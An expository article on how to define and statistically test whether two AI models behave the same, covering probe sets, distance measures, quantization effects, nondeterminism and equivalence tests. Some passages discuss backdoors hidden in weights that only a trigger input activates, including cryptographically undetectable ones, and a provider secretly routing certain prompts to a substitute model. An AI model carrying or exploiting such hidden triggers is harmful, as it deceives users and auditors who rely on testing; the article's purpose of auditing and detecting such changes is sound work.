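# Defining behavioral equivalence of AI models through finite probe sets

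## Models, probes and the limits of agreement

Two AI models are behaviorally equivalent if they respond in the same way to every input. Networks with quite different internals may therefore be equivalent, and compressing or retraining a copy of a network may make it no longer equivalent to the original. Nobody can try every input, so in practice people run both models on a finite number of inputs and call the models equivalent if the results match. Most research on the subject concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

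Several groups rely on such judgments. A business that builds on somebody else's model usually reaches it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and asks for a fixed or "pinned" version. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the model behind an ID, but warns that updates to the surrounding servers can slightly alter behavior. Developers who compress a model want the smaller copy to act like the original. Auditors of a model retrained for a new task want to know what else the retraining changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) points out that regulators assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it.

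### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given such a string, called the prompt, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a model should put most of the probability on "Berlin", much less on "Bonn" and even less on "Paris". The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the string, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit.

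In the notation of *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), a model is a function from strings of tokens to probability distributions over tokens. Chaining the steps gives the probability of a whole output $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ after a prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Each prompt determines a probability distribution over complete outputs, and the text a user sees is one sample from it. A claim of equivalence is about this map from prompts to distributions.

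A toy case from Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, shows where the probabilities come from. The prompt is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three words. The network's last step gives each word a raw score, its logit: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". To turn logits $z_i$ into probabilities, the software exponentiates them and divides each by the total, an operation known as softmax:

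$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the user or the provider chooses. With $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, here about −0.42 for "cat". At $T = 0.5$ the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at $T = 2$ it falls to about 0.50. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding.

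The logits depend on the prompt and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized body of text. Quantization rounds the weights so that each can be stored in fewer bits. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calculates that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, takes up 0.496 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 0.124 gigabytes at 8 bits.

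Quantizing a model can save a lot of memory, but the effects on behavior are hard to predict. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-70B needed 53.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 148.2 for the 16-bit original, and that its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%. The accuracy of the 8-bit copy, which should in theory stay closer to the original, fell to 65.1%. The number of bits is evidently a poor guide to how a copy will behave, so each copy has to be tested.

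### How a comparison runs

A comparison involves a reference model, which serves as the standard, and a candidate model, which is claimed to behave like it. The tester chooses a finite set of inputs, called the probe set, and gives each input, or probe, to both models. A comparison rule determines whether two outputs, or two sets of sampled outputs, count as the same. The models agree on the probe set if their outputs count as the same on every probe. Some claims of equivalence also include a tolerance, the largest difference the claim allows.

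Whether two models count as equivalent can depend entirely on the rule used to compare their outputs. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in its original 16-bit form with a copy that has 8-bit weights. The probes were 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and the output on each was the answer letter with the highest logit. The original got 49.6% of the questions right and the copy 49.5%, so the copy would pass if only total scores were compared, as they often are in published claims about compressed models. But the two gave different letters on 5.0% of the questions, about 420 of them, so the copy fails under a rule that requires the same letter on every probe. The scores are close because the answers the copy newly got wrong and those it newly got right almost cancel out. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8%, higher than both of the others, yet gave a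 different letter from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of the questions.

Matching letters are a fairly weak form of agreement. Two models can both answer "B" when one gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, and the rule would not detect the difference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, object to greedy comparisons because they check only the most likely token at each step, whereas users commonly sample from the whole distribution. Their procedure collects several sampled outputs per probe from each model and tests whether both collections could plausibly have come from one distribution. Applied to commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 as differing from the weights that Meta had released.

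One complaint about probes is that benchmarks of short questions cover only a small fraction of the prompts people send. Someone who uses a model to write code or summarize long documents may learn little from agreement on such benchmarks.

### One difference refutes, agreement does not confirm

Chauvin and colleagues count two services as equivalent if and only if their response distributions are the same for all prompts. A single prompt on which the distributions differ therefore refutes equivalence. Agreement on a finite probe set, however large, is not by itself evidence about any other prompt, since one can always describe a candidate that matches the reference on that set and differs everywhere else. Ruling out such a candidate because nobody would build it requires a further premise about how people make models, which the test results do not establish. Every argument from agreement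 on some inputs to sameness on the rest needs a premise of this kind, either about how the models were built or about where future inputs will come from.

Refuting equivalence can take very little computation. The same researchers repeatedly sent models the prompt "x", requested one token, and recorded its log-probabilities. This was enough to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights and so affect its output even on unrelated prompts. The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Passing the test shows only that an endpoint's response to "x" has not detectably changed, which is good evidence against ordinary kinds of change but very little evidence against a change deliberately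 confined to a few prompts.

A difference between outputs refutes equivalence only if it reflects a difference between the models rather than chance. At temperatures above 0, two runs of the same model will differ by chance, and even greedy decoding does not remove the problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

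The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, and a different order can give a slightly different sum. With software that held the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In the original runs, the most common of the 80 texts appeared only 78 times, so a tester who compared two of those runs word for word would have found a mismatch more than nine times in ten and concluded that the model was not equivalent to itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also matter.

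*API-TAIL* (2026) documents that honest providers also introduce variation by serving the same model at different temperatures, with or without penalties for repeating words, and with default instructions placed before the user's prompt, usually without telling anyone. Whether such settings count as part of "the model" depends on the question. A customer whose product has broken may not care whether the weights or the settings changed, but the distinction matters a great deal to someone who suspects a provider of swapping in a cheaper model. In either case, a difference refutes equivalence only if it is larger than the differences among the reference model's own outputs under the conditions the claim permits.

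### Why nobody can test every prompt

The gap between agreement and equivalence would close if testers could simply run through all the inputs. The Llama-3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, about the length of a longish sentence, is

$$128{,}256^{20} \approx 10^{102}.$$

A machine that had tried a billion twenty-token prompts per second since the beginning of the universe would by now have covered less than one part in $10^{75}$ of them. Twenty tokens is also short for a prompt. Krishnamurthy puts the typical context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, at around 100,000 tokens, and the number of possible prompts of that length has more than 500,000 digits.

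Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but excluding them does not help much. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{20}$ prompts of 20 tokens, and the same machine would need over 3,000 years to go through them.

A tester who sees only outputs can never fully determine a model's output distribution for even one prompt. There are about $10^{255}$ possible outputs of 50 tokens, and ten or a hundred samples give only an estimate of the distribution over them, subject to sampling error. Agreement between two models on a probe is therefore already an inference, even before considering prompts outside the probe set.

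### A candidate that differs in one place

Suppose a company says that its service runs a certain reference model, but a small program sends any prompt containing the word "warfarin", the name of a blood thinner, to a cheaper model. All other prompts go to the reference. Treated as a single model, the service is a candidate that equals its reference except on one set of prompts. The divergence region is that set, the inputs on which the two differ under the comparison rule.

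The case is invented but plausible. Chauvin and colleagues note that some providers might quietly serve different variants "based on query characteristics". The same pattern could come from a fine-tuning run that accidentally changed the model's behavior on one topic, or from a backdoor, a modification someone has hidden in the weights that a particular input triggers. A tester who sees only outputs cannot tell these causes apart, and for many purposes does not need to.

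If "warfarin" were a single token, the region would contain roughly one in 6,400 of all 20-token prompts, or about $10^{98}$ prompts. A more useful measure in practice is the divergence rate, the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution falls in the region. Suppose that warfarin is mentioned in one in 10,000 requests in the service's general traffic, and in one in 50 requests from a hospital pharmacy. A tester who draws 1,000 probes at random from the general traffic will miss the region about nine times in ten, and so will usually report agreement. A tester who draws 1,000 from the pharmacy traffic to test the same candidate will almost certainly find the difference, which matters for patients.

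Repeating a probe such as "What is the capital of Germany?" does not expose the warfarin service, which answers it from the reference model every time. Repetition would expose the cruder cheating that *API-TAIL* deals with, in which a provider sends a random fraction of requests (10% in the main experiments) to a substitute model regardless of the prompt. A tester can send such a provider any prompt and, with enough repetitions, will receive the substitute's answers.

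## What it can mean for two models to behave the same

The warfarin service answers almost every prompt exactly as its reference model does. A customer who never asks about blood thinners could reasonably call the two the same and a hospital pharmacist could reasonably disagree, because each means something different by "the same". At least eight notions of sameness are in use. They run roughly from strict to loose, although the last few don't fit that order.

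### From weights to distributions

The strictest notion is having the same weights, $\theta = \theta'$, where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two networks with the same architecture. Anyone who has both weight files can check this by comparing them, without running any probes.

Networks with different weights may still compute the same function, meaning that

$$f(x) = f'(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

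*Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) defines equivalence this way for networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output. In one common design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU, which keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Swapping two neurons along with their weights, or doubling the weights on a neuron's inputs and halving the weight on its output, gives a different weight file but the same function.

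The two networks need not even be the same size. Xia and Xu give an example with four neurons,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 \cdot x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1 \cdot x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2 \cdot x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_2 \cdot x),$$

and another with two,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((a_1 + a_2) \cdot x\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-(a_1 + a_2) \cdot x\big).$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$ for every number $t$, both compute $(a_1 + a_2) \cdot x$.

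In a language model, "the function" could mean the map from prompts to logits or the map from prompts to probabilities. Only the probabilities affect what users see, so a slightly looser notion is to have the same output distribution on every prompt:

$$P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all prompts } x \text{ and outputs } y.$$

Suppose a second network gives "cat", "ball" and "car" the logits 12.0, 11.0 and 10.1, where the toy network of the previous section gave 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The two networks differ as maps to logits, but softmax cancels the common factor $e^{10}$, so both assign the probabilities 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

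One can also restrict the prompts. Gao and colleagues draw them from a stated distribution $\pi$ and ask whether

$$\pi(x)\,P(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\,Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Wherever $\pi(x) = 0$, both sides are zero whatever the models output. The warfarin service therefore passes if no prompt drawn from $\pi$ contains the word "warfarin". In the simulations Gao and colleagues ran to evaluate their test, each $\pi$ covered only 25 short strings from Wikipedia, so two models that matched on those 25 prompts counted as equal.

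### Nearly the same

Exact equality of distributions is more than most people need. The usual way to relax it is to set a tolerance on some measure of distance, and the two most common measures are total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_v |p_v - q_v|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of outputs. KL divergence is the average gap in log-probability over outputs of the reference model, and it has no upper limit. If a candidate gives the three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, its total variation from the toy network is 0.059 and the KL divergence is about 0.009. The candidate would pass with a tolerance of 0.1 in total variation, even though the two distributions differ.

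A tolerance applied to each prompt can be much stricter than the same tolerance applied to an average. The cheap model behind the warfarin service could disagree completely with the reference on every warfarin prompt and still have an average total variation of at most 0.0001 over general traffic, where one request in 10,000 mentions the drug.

The choice of measure matters too. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence had no such fixed relation to that share. Felicio also paired copies of different models, measured on different texts. The copy with the lower KL divergence had the larger share of changed positions in 10.8%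 of pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation did in 1.3%. A KL tolerance found acceptable on math problems may therefore allow the most likely token to change far more often on encyclopedia text.

Many users care only about the top answer. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, call two classifiers argmax equivalent if

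$$\arg\max_i f_i(x) = \arg\max_i f'_i(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

In their example, one model gives three options the scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and the other gives 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15, so both choose the middle option. Requiring the same choice is not simply looser than requiring outputs to agree within a tolerance. On a yes-or-no question, models that give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 choose different answers, although they are only 0.02 apart in total variation. Models that give it 0.9 and 0.51 choose the same answer, although they are 0.39 apart.

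Felicio connects the two by proving that the top choice can change only if the total variation is at least half the reference's margin between its two most likely tokens. For the top choice to change, the probability lost by the old top token plus the probability gained by the new one must be at least the margin, and neither amount can exceed the total variation. In the toy network, the probability of "cat" exceeds that of "ball" by 0.417, so any candidate whose total variation from the network is at most 0.2 will still put "cat" first.

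A still weaker condition is having the same score on a task. With $s = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it says

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s\big(x_i, f'(x_i)\big),$$

which allows the two models to fail on entirely different questions.

The last notion comes from cryptography and concerns what an observer with limited computing power could find. Let $D$ be any efficient program that can query a model and then outputs 0 or 1, its guess as to which model it has queried. The models are indistinguishable if, for every such program,

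$$\big|\Pr[D^{f} = 1] - \Pr[D^{f'} = 1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for an $\varepsilon$ too small to matter in any feasible number of attempts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, apply the idea to backdoors that exist but that nobody without the key can feasibly find. It is a loose notion in that it permits real differences, even drastic ones. In another way it is stricter than equal scores, since an observer can tell apart two models that fail on different questions just by asking the questions.

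### What a probe set can separate

Suppose the models are deterministic and the comparison rule requires identical outputs. For a probe set $S$, write $f \sim_S g$ if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$. This is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense. Every model matches itself, and if $f$ matches $g$, then $g$ matches $f$. If $f$ matches $g$ and $g$ matches $h$, then $f(x) = g(x) = h(x)$ on every probe, so $f$ matches $h$.

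This equivalence relation sorts models into classes, each containing all the models that give the same list of answers. Ten yes-or-no probes have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists, so they sort all possible models into at most 1,024 classes.

Adding a probe to $S$ can split a class but can never merge two classes. Models that already differ on some probe in $S$ still differ on it, while models that agree on all of $S$ may disagree on the new probe. For example, if three models have answered every question alike and then answer a new one "yes", "yes" and "no", the third is no longer in the same class as the first two.

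Agreement everywhere is the same relation with $S$ replaced by the set of all inputs. Models that agree everywhere also agree on any probe set, so $\sim_S$ is either coarser than agreement everywhere or equal to it. The two are equal only if $S$ distinguishes every pair of models under consideration that compute different functions. No finite set does this for the one-layer ReLU networks that Xia and Xu study if the networks have at least two inputs and two neurons.

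The argument works only if the comparison rule sorts outputs into separate groups, as "same text" and "same letter" do. If the rule is instead that a human judge sees no important difference, $f$ may match $g$ and $g$ may match $h$ without $f$ matching $h$.

Chaining comparisons also requires using the same probes each time. If $f$ and $g$ agree on $S$, and $g$ and $h$ agree on a different set $T$, then $f$ and $h$ are guaranteed to agree only on the probes in both $S$ and $T$. A developer who draws fresh probes for each release therefore can't chain the results, even if every comparison finds perfect agreement.

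### How small changes add up

Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that approximate equivalences need not be transitive. This causes trouble for a model that its developer updates often, because each version can match the previous one within a set tolerance while the latest differs from the first by more than that, even on the same probes.

Suppose a developer compares each version of a model with the one before on 1,000 probes and allows up to 1% of the answers to change. Each of the next ten updates changes five answers, never the same ones twice. Every version passes, because it differs from the one before on only 0.5% of the probes. But version 3 already differs from the original on fifteen answers, more than the ten allowed, and version 10 differs on fifty, or 5%.

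In general, if $d(f, g)$ is the share of probes on which $f$ and $g$ give different answers, then

$$d(v_0, v_{10}) \le d(v_0, v_1) + d(v_1, v_2) + \dots + d(v_9, v_{10}).$$

The total may well be smaller than the sum, because a later change can undo an earlier one. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this on 2,400 decisions by a model with 9 billion weights. Moving the 16-bit model from one serving program to another changed 8 decisions, and then replacing it with an 8-bit copy changed 51. The two steps together changed 47. Someone who checks each version only against its predecessor cannot tell whether the changes are canceling out or adding up.

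KL divergence is worse in this respect because it doesn't obey the inequality. Felicio explains that when a small disturbance shifts the logits by $\epsilon$, the KL divergence grows as $\epsilon^2$. Ten equal shifts in the same direction therefore produce about a hundred times the divergence of one. If ten updates each have a divergence of 0.001, the final model could have a divergence of about 0.1 from the original, ten times the sum of the individual divergences.

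Medical researchers call this problem "biocreep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a negligible margin. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly inferior treatment can become the standard for the next round of trials. As a remedy, *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, proposes basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo.

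The corresponding remedy for models is to compare every version with the original and measure the tolerance from there. Providers retire old models, so a customer who wants to do this should save the original's outputs while it is still running. Saved outputs can only be used for comparisons on the same prompts, so the customer should save outputs for many more prompts than the first comparison needs.

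### Equal scores, different answers

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the reference gets question $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the same for the candidate. The difference in their scores is

$$\left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (a_i - b_i) \right|, \quad \text{and the share of flips is} \quad \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |a_i - b_i|.$$

Gains and losses cancel in the scores, as they did for the 8-bit copy that Khan and T tested, but both count as flips.

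The term "flips" comes from *Accuracy is Not All You Need* by Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024). They applied six quantization methods to several Llama 2 and Yi models and tested the quantized copies on seven tasks. Accuracy typically changed by 0–2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which they say would increase the number of flips by 20–40%.

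It is surprising that the gains and losses nearly balance, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a wrong answer can change and still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by noting that models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so small disturbances change those more easily, about twice as often or more in their data. Suppose the original model gets half the questions right on a four-option test. If its wrong answers change twice as often as its right ones, and each changed wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of becoming right, the gains would offset two-thirds of the losses. The real odds are somewhat better than one in three because the remaining options aren't equally likely, so the explanation seems sound even if it doesn't predict an exact balance.

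Later, larger comparisons gave the same result. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on a single task. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right. Exact ties are more likely on a small test, and Singh warns against treating this case as typical.

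Blagojevich and Sunderland used a much larger test, with 31,275 questions. A 4-bit copy of a model with 27 billion weights got only six fewer right than the original, but 1,000 of its answers were different. Of these, 436 changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

Conversely, two compressed models can differ from the original by the same amount and still differ widely in accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, adjusted so that both changed about the same share of its token choices on math problems. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Neither accuracy nor the share of changed choices can therefore replace the other, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is meant as a drop-in replacement,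 so it should be judged by its distance from the original. That seems right for a company whose software relies on the old answers, but someone who just wants the best model that fits on a laptop has no reason to object when a wrong answer becomes right.

### The same weights on different machines

Identical weights don't guarantee identical outputs on real hardware, and the differences can have a large effect on scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, processor count and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a math competition, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three of the test's 30 questions. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

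Near-ties between candidates for the next word caused the responses to diverge. At the point where two of them diverged, one set-up gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each response then continued from a different word.

A restart alone can change a model's decisions. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the serving program vLLM with identical settings, between 0 and 22 of the 2,400 decisions changed, depending on the model and the number format. After one restart of the 27-billion-weight model, only 6.7% of the records had exactly the same logits as before, but only 4 decisions had changed. The two runs used the same weights, yet they fail any test for identical distributions and pass a test for the same top answer with a tolerance of 0.2%.

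The article from Thinking Machines suggests that a served model is a function of the whole batch of requests the server receives at once. If the server receives exactly the same batch again, it will return the same outputs. But each user controls only one prompt in the batch and can't see the rest, so whether the service is deterministic depends on whether one counts the single prompt or the whole batch as its input.

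### What a claim of equivalence has to name

Most of these notions have a common form. Let $X$ be a set of inputs, $\rho$ a measure of how much two outputs differ, and $\tau$ a tolerance. Then $f$ and $g$ are equivalent on $X$, under $\rho$ and within $\tau$, if

$$\rho\big(f(x), g(x)\big) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

or if the average over a stated distribution on $X$ is at most $\tau$. Function equality is the case in which $X$ contains every input, $\rho$ detects any difference, and $\tau$ is zero. If any of the three is missing, "equivalent" has no definite meaning, since the same pair of models may pass under one choice and fail under another.

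People who try to prove equivalence mathematically usually state how large a difference they allow. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines two networks as $\epsilon$-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than $\epsilon$ on every input in a given set. People who release compressed models tend to leave this limit out. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Ten used only words such as "matches", without a number.

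The comparison rule deserves as much care as the tolerance, because two testers with different rules could give the same model very different scores. Singh took one model's written solutions to a set of math problems and changed only the filter that picks out the final answer, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Transitivity is a reason to withhold the name "equivalence" from some relations looser than function equality, but not from all of them. A relation with a tolerance is usually not transitive, so it isn't an equivalence relation, and calling it one invites the mistake of assuming that a chain of small updates must end in an equivalent model. Argmax equivalence and exact agreement on ten probes, however, are transitive. Function equality also depends on choices such as what counts as the output. The networks whose logits differ by 10 are equal if the output is probabilities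 but unequal if it is logits. Under a strict enough version, a model would not even be equivalent to itself after a restart, which makes that version useless to anyone deciding whether to accept an update.

The purist is right about the unqualified word, because most readers will take it as a claim about every prompt. A more precise claim would be "gives the same letter as the 16-bit original on at least 99% of these 8,398 multiple-choice questions." Anyone with both models can check this, and Khan and T's 8-bit copy would fail because it gives the same letter on only 95%.

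## Statistical tests of whether two models differ

Khan and T could count mismatched letters because each of their models gave one fixed answer per question. When the outputs are random samples, the tester has to collect many from each model and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

### Model equality testing

Most later work uses Gao and colleagues' model equality testing as its baseline. The null hypothesis is that the reference's distribution $P$ and the candidate's distribution $Q$ are equal on a stated set of prompts, and the tester rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. In the main simulations, the models continued 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages for up to 50 tokens each. The tester drew 250 outputs from each model, an average of 10 per prompt.

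The next step is to measure how far apart the two collections are. This takes a kernel, a function $k$ that gives a similarity score to any two outputs. Let $y$ and $y'$ be independent outputs of the reference, and $z$ and $z'$ independent outputs of the candidate, all for the same prompt. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_k(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)],$$

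averaged over the prompts. If the two models have the same distribution, outputs from different models are on average as similar as outputs from one model, and the terms cancel.

The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two outputs have the same token:

$$k(y, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = z_i\}.$$

Gao and colleagues call it the Hamming kernel, after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ. Suppose the output is a single word, either "yes" or "no", and the reference answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the candidate with probability 0.6. Two reference outputs match with probability 0.82, two candidate outputs match with probability 0.52, and a reference output matches a candidate output with probability 0.58. The MMD is therefore $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$.

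The tester doesn't know these probabilities, so the MMD has to be estimated from the samples, and the estimate is rarely exactly zero even for identical models. To see how large it gets by chance, the team drew both collections from the reference, computed the estimate, and repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the estimate was at least as large as the one for the actual candidate. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will raise a false alarm about one time in twenty when the models are identical. If reference samples are scarce, the tester can instead use a permutation test, which pools the outputs of both models, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes the estimate.

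The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Across quantized and watermarked copies of five models, the median power was 77.4%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text so as to recognize it later.) The median conceals a great deal of variation, as some of the team's results show:

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
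|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The test with the Hamming kernel also had low power against copies that stored their weights in 16 bits instead of 32 (the fp16 format), and its power rose only slowly with more samples. Other tests eventually detected the fp16 copies every time, so the copies did differ from the original, and the Hamming kernel was largely insensitive to the difference.

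### How the kernel decides which differences count

For a single prompt, the MMD with the Hamming kernel works out to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \sum_{v} \big[P(y_i = v) - Q(y_i = v)\big]^2,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, while another answers "New Angeles" or "Los York". Each word is equally frequent at each position in both models, so the MMD is exactly zero, and no number of samples would reveal that the second model talks nonsense.

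*Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives another definition of the MMD that explains this. The MMD is the most that the average of a function of the output can differ between the two models, where the function must be one the kernel allows and no larger than a fixed size (Gao and colleagues use the square of the MMD). The functions the Hamming kernel allows add up a separate score for each token at each position, so none of them can give "York" a higher score after "New" than after "Los".

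With enough samples, some kernels can detect any difference between two output distributions. One is the one-hot kernel, which scores 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Its MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal, but ten samples of a 50-token text may contain no duplicates, and then every term in the estimate is zero. A kernel that compares all the substrings of two texts can also detect any difference, but it is slow to compute. A kernel that records only whether an answer is correct detects only differences in accuracy. The choice of kernel therefore determines which differences a test can detect, and with few samples, a kernel that ignores some differences can make the test more powerful.

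The Hamming test can also exaggerate a trivial difference. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ran it on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and it rejected equality in every trial. The service left out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test rejected equality in only 21% of trials.

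The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of kernel. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial Llama endpoints, and 11 failed. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. For the smaller models, they tested 20 coding problems and 20 general instructions as well as the Wikipedia snippets. The Llama-3.1 8B endpoints from Fireworks and Groq both passed on Wikipedia, but the Fireworks endpoint failed on both other sets and the Groq endpoint failed on code. The researchers suspect that tasks requiring more knowledge are more sensitive to quantization.

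### Showing that two models are close

A test may fail to reject equality because the models are equal or because it has too little power. In the table above, the test detects the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, so the copy passes 92% of the time. The original would pass about 95% of the time, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart. Smaller samples also make a pass more likely, which gives vendors an incentive to test as little as possible.

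Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than eleven thousand paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be statistically significant.

An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the models on some measure, such as accuracy, and let $\tau$ be the tolerance. The tester now assumes that the difference is too large, $|\Delta| \ge \tau$, and has to produce evidence that it isn't. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST, with the null hypotheses

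$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -\tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge \tau.$$

If the tester can reject both $\Delta \le -\tau$ and $\Delta \ge \tau$ at the 5% level, they conclude that the difference lies within the tolerance $\tau$. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for $\Delta$ fits between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose a candidate scores half a point lower than the reference, with a standard error of one point. The interval runs from 2.1 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so the tester can conclude that the models are equivalent within three points but not within two.

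An equivalence test needs a tolerance because no finite sample can show that a difference is exactly zero. Singh recommends declaring the tolerance in advance and notes that every equivalence claim then has a required sample size. Suppose a compressed model is exactly as accurate as its original, although 4% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The tester needs about 3,400 probes for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within one percentage point, and about 13,700 for half a point. Under this test, a vendor who collects too little data fails to establish equivalence, so vendors have an incentive to collect enough.

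A difference test and an equivalence test can both reject their null hypotheses on the same data without contradiction. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well models solve the same kinds of puzzles in English and in Korean. All 12 models that scored high enough to test were equivalent in the two languages, with a tolerance of 10 points. A difference test also found a gap for four of them, of at most 4.8 points.

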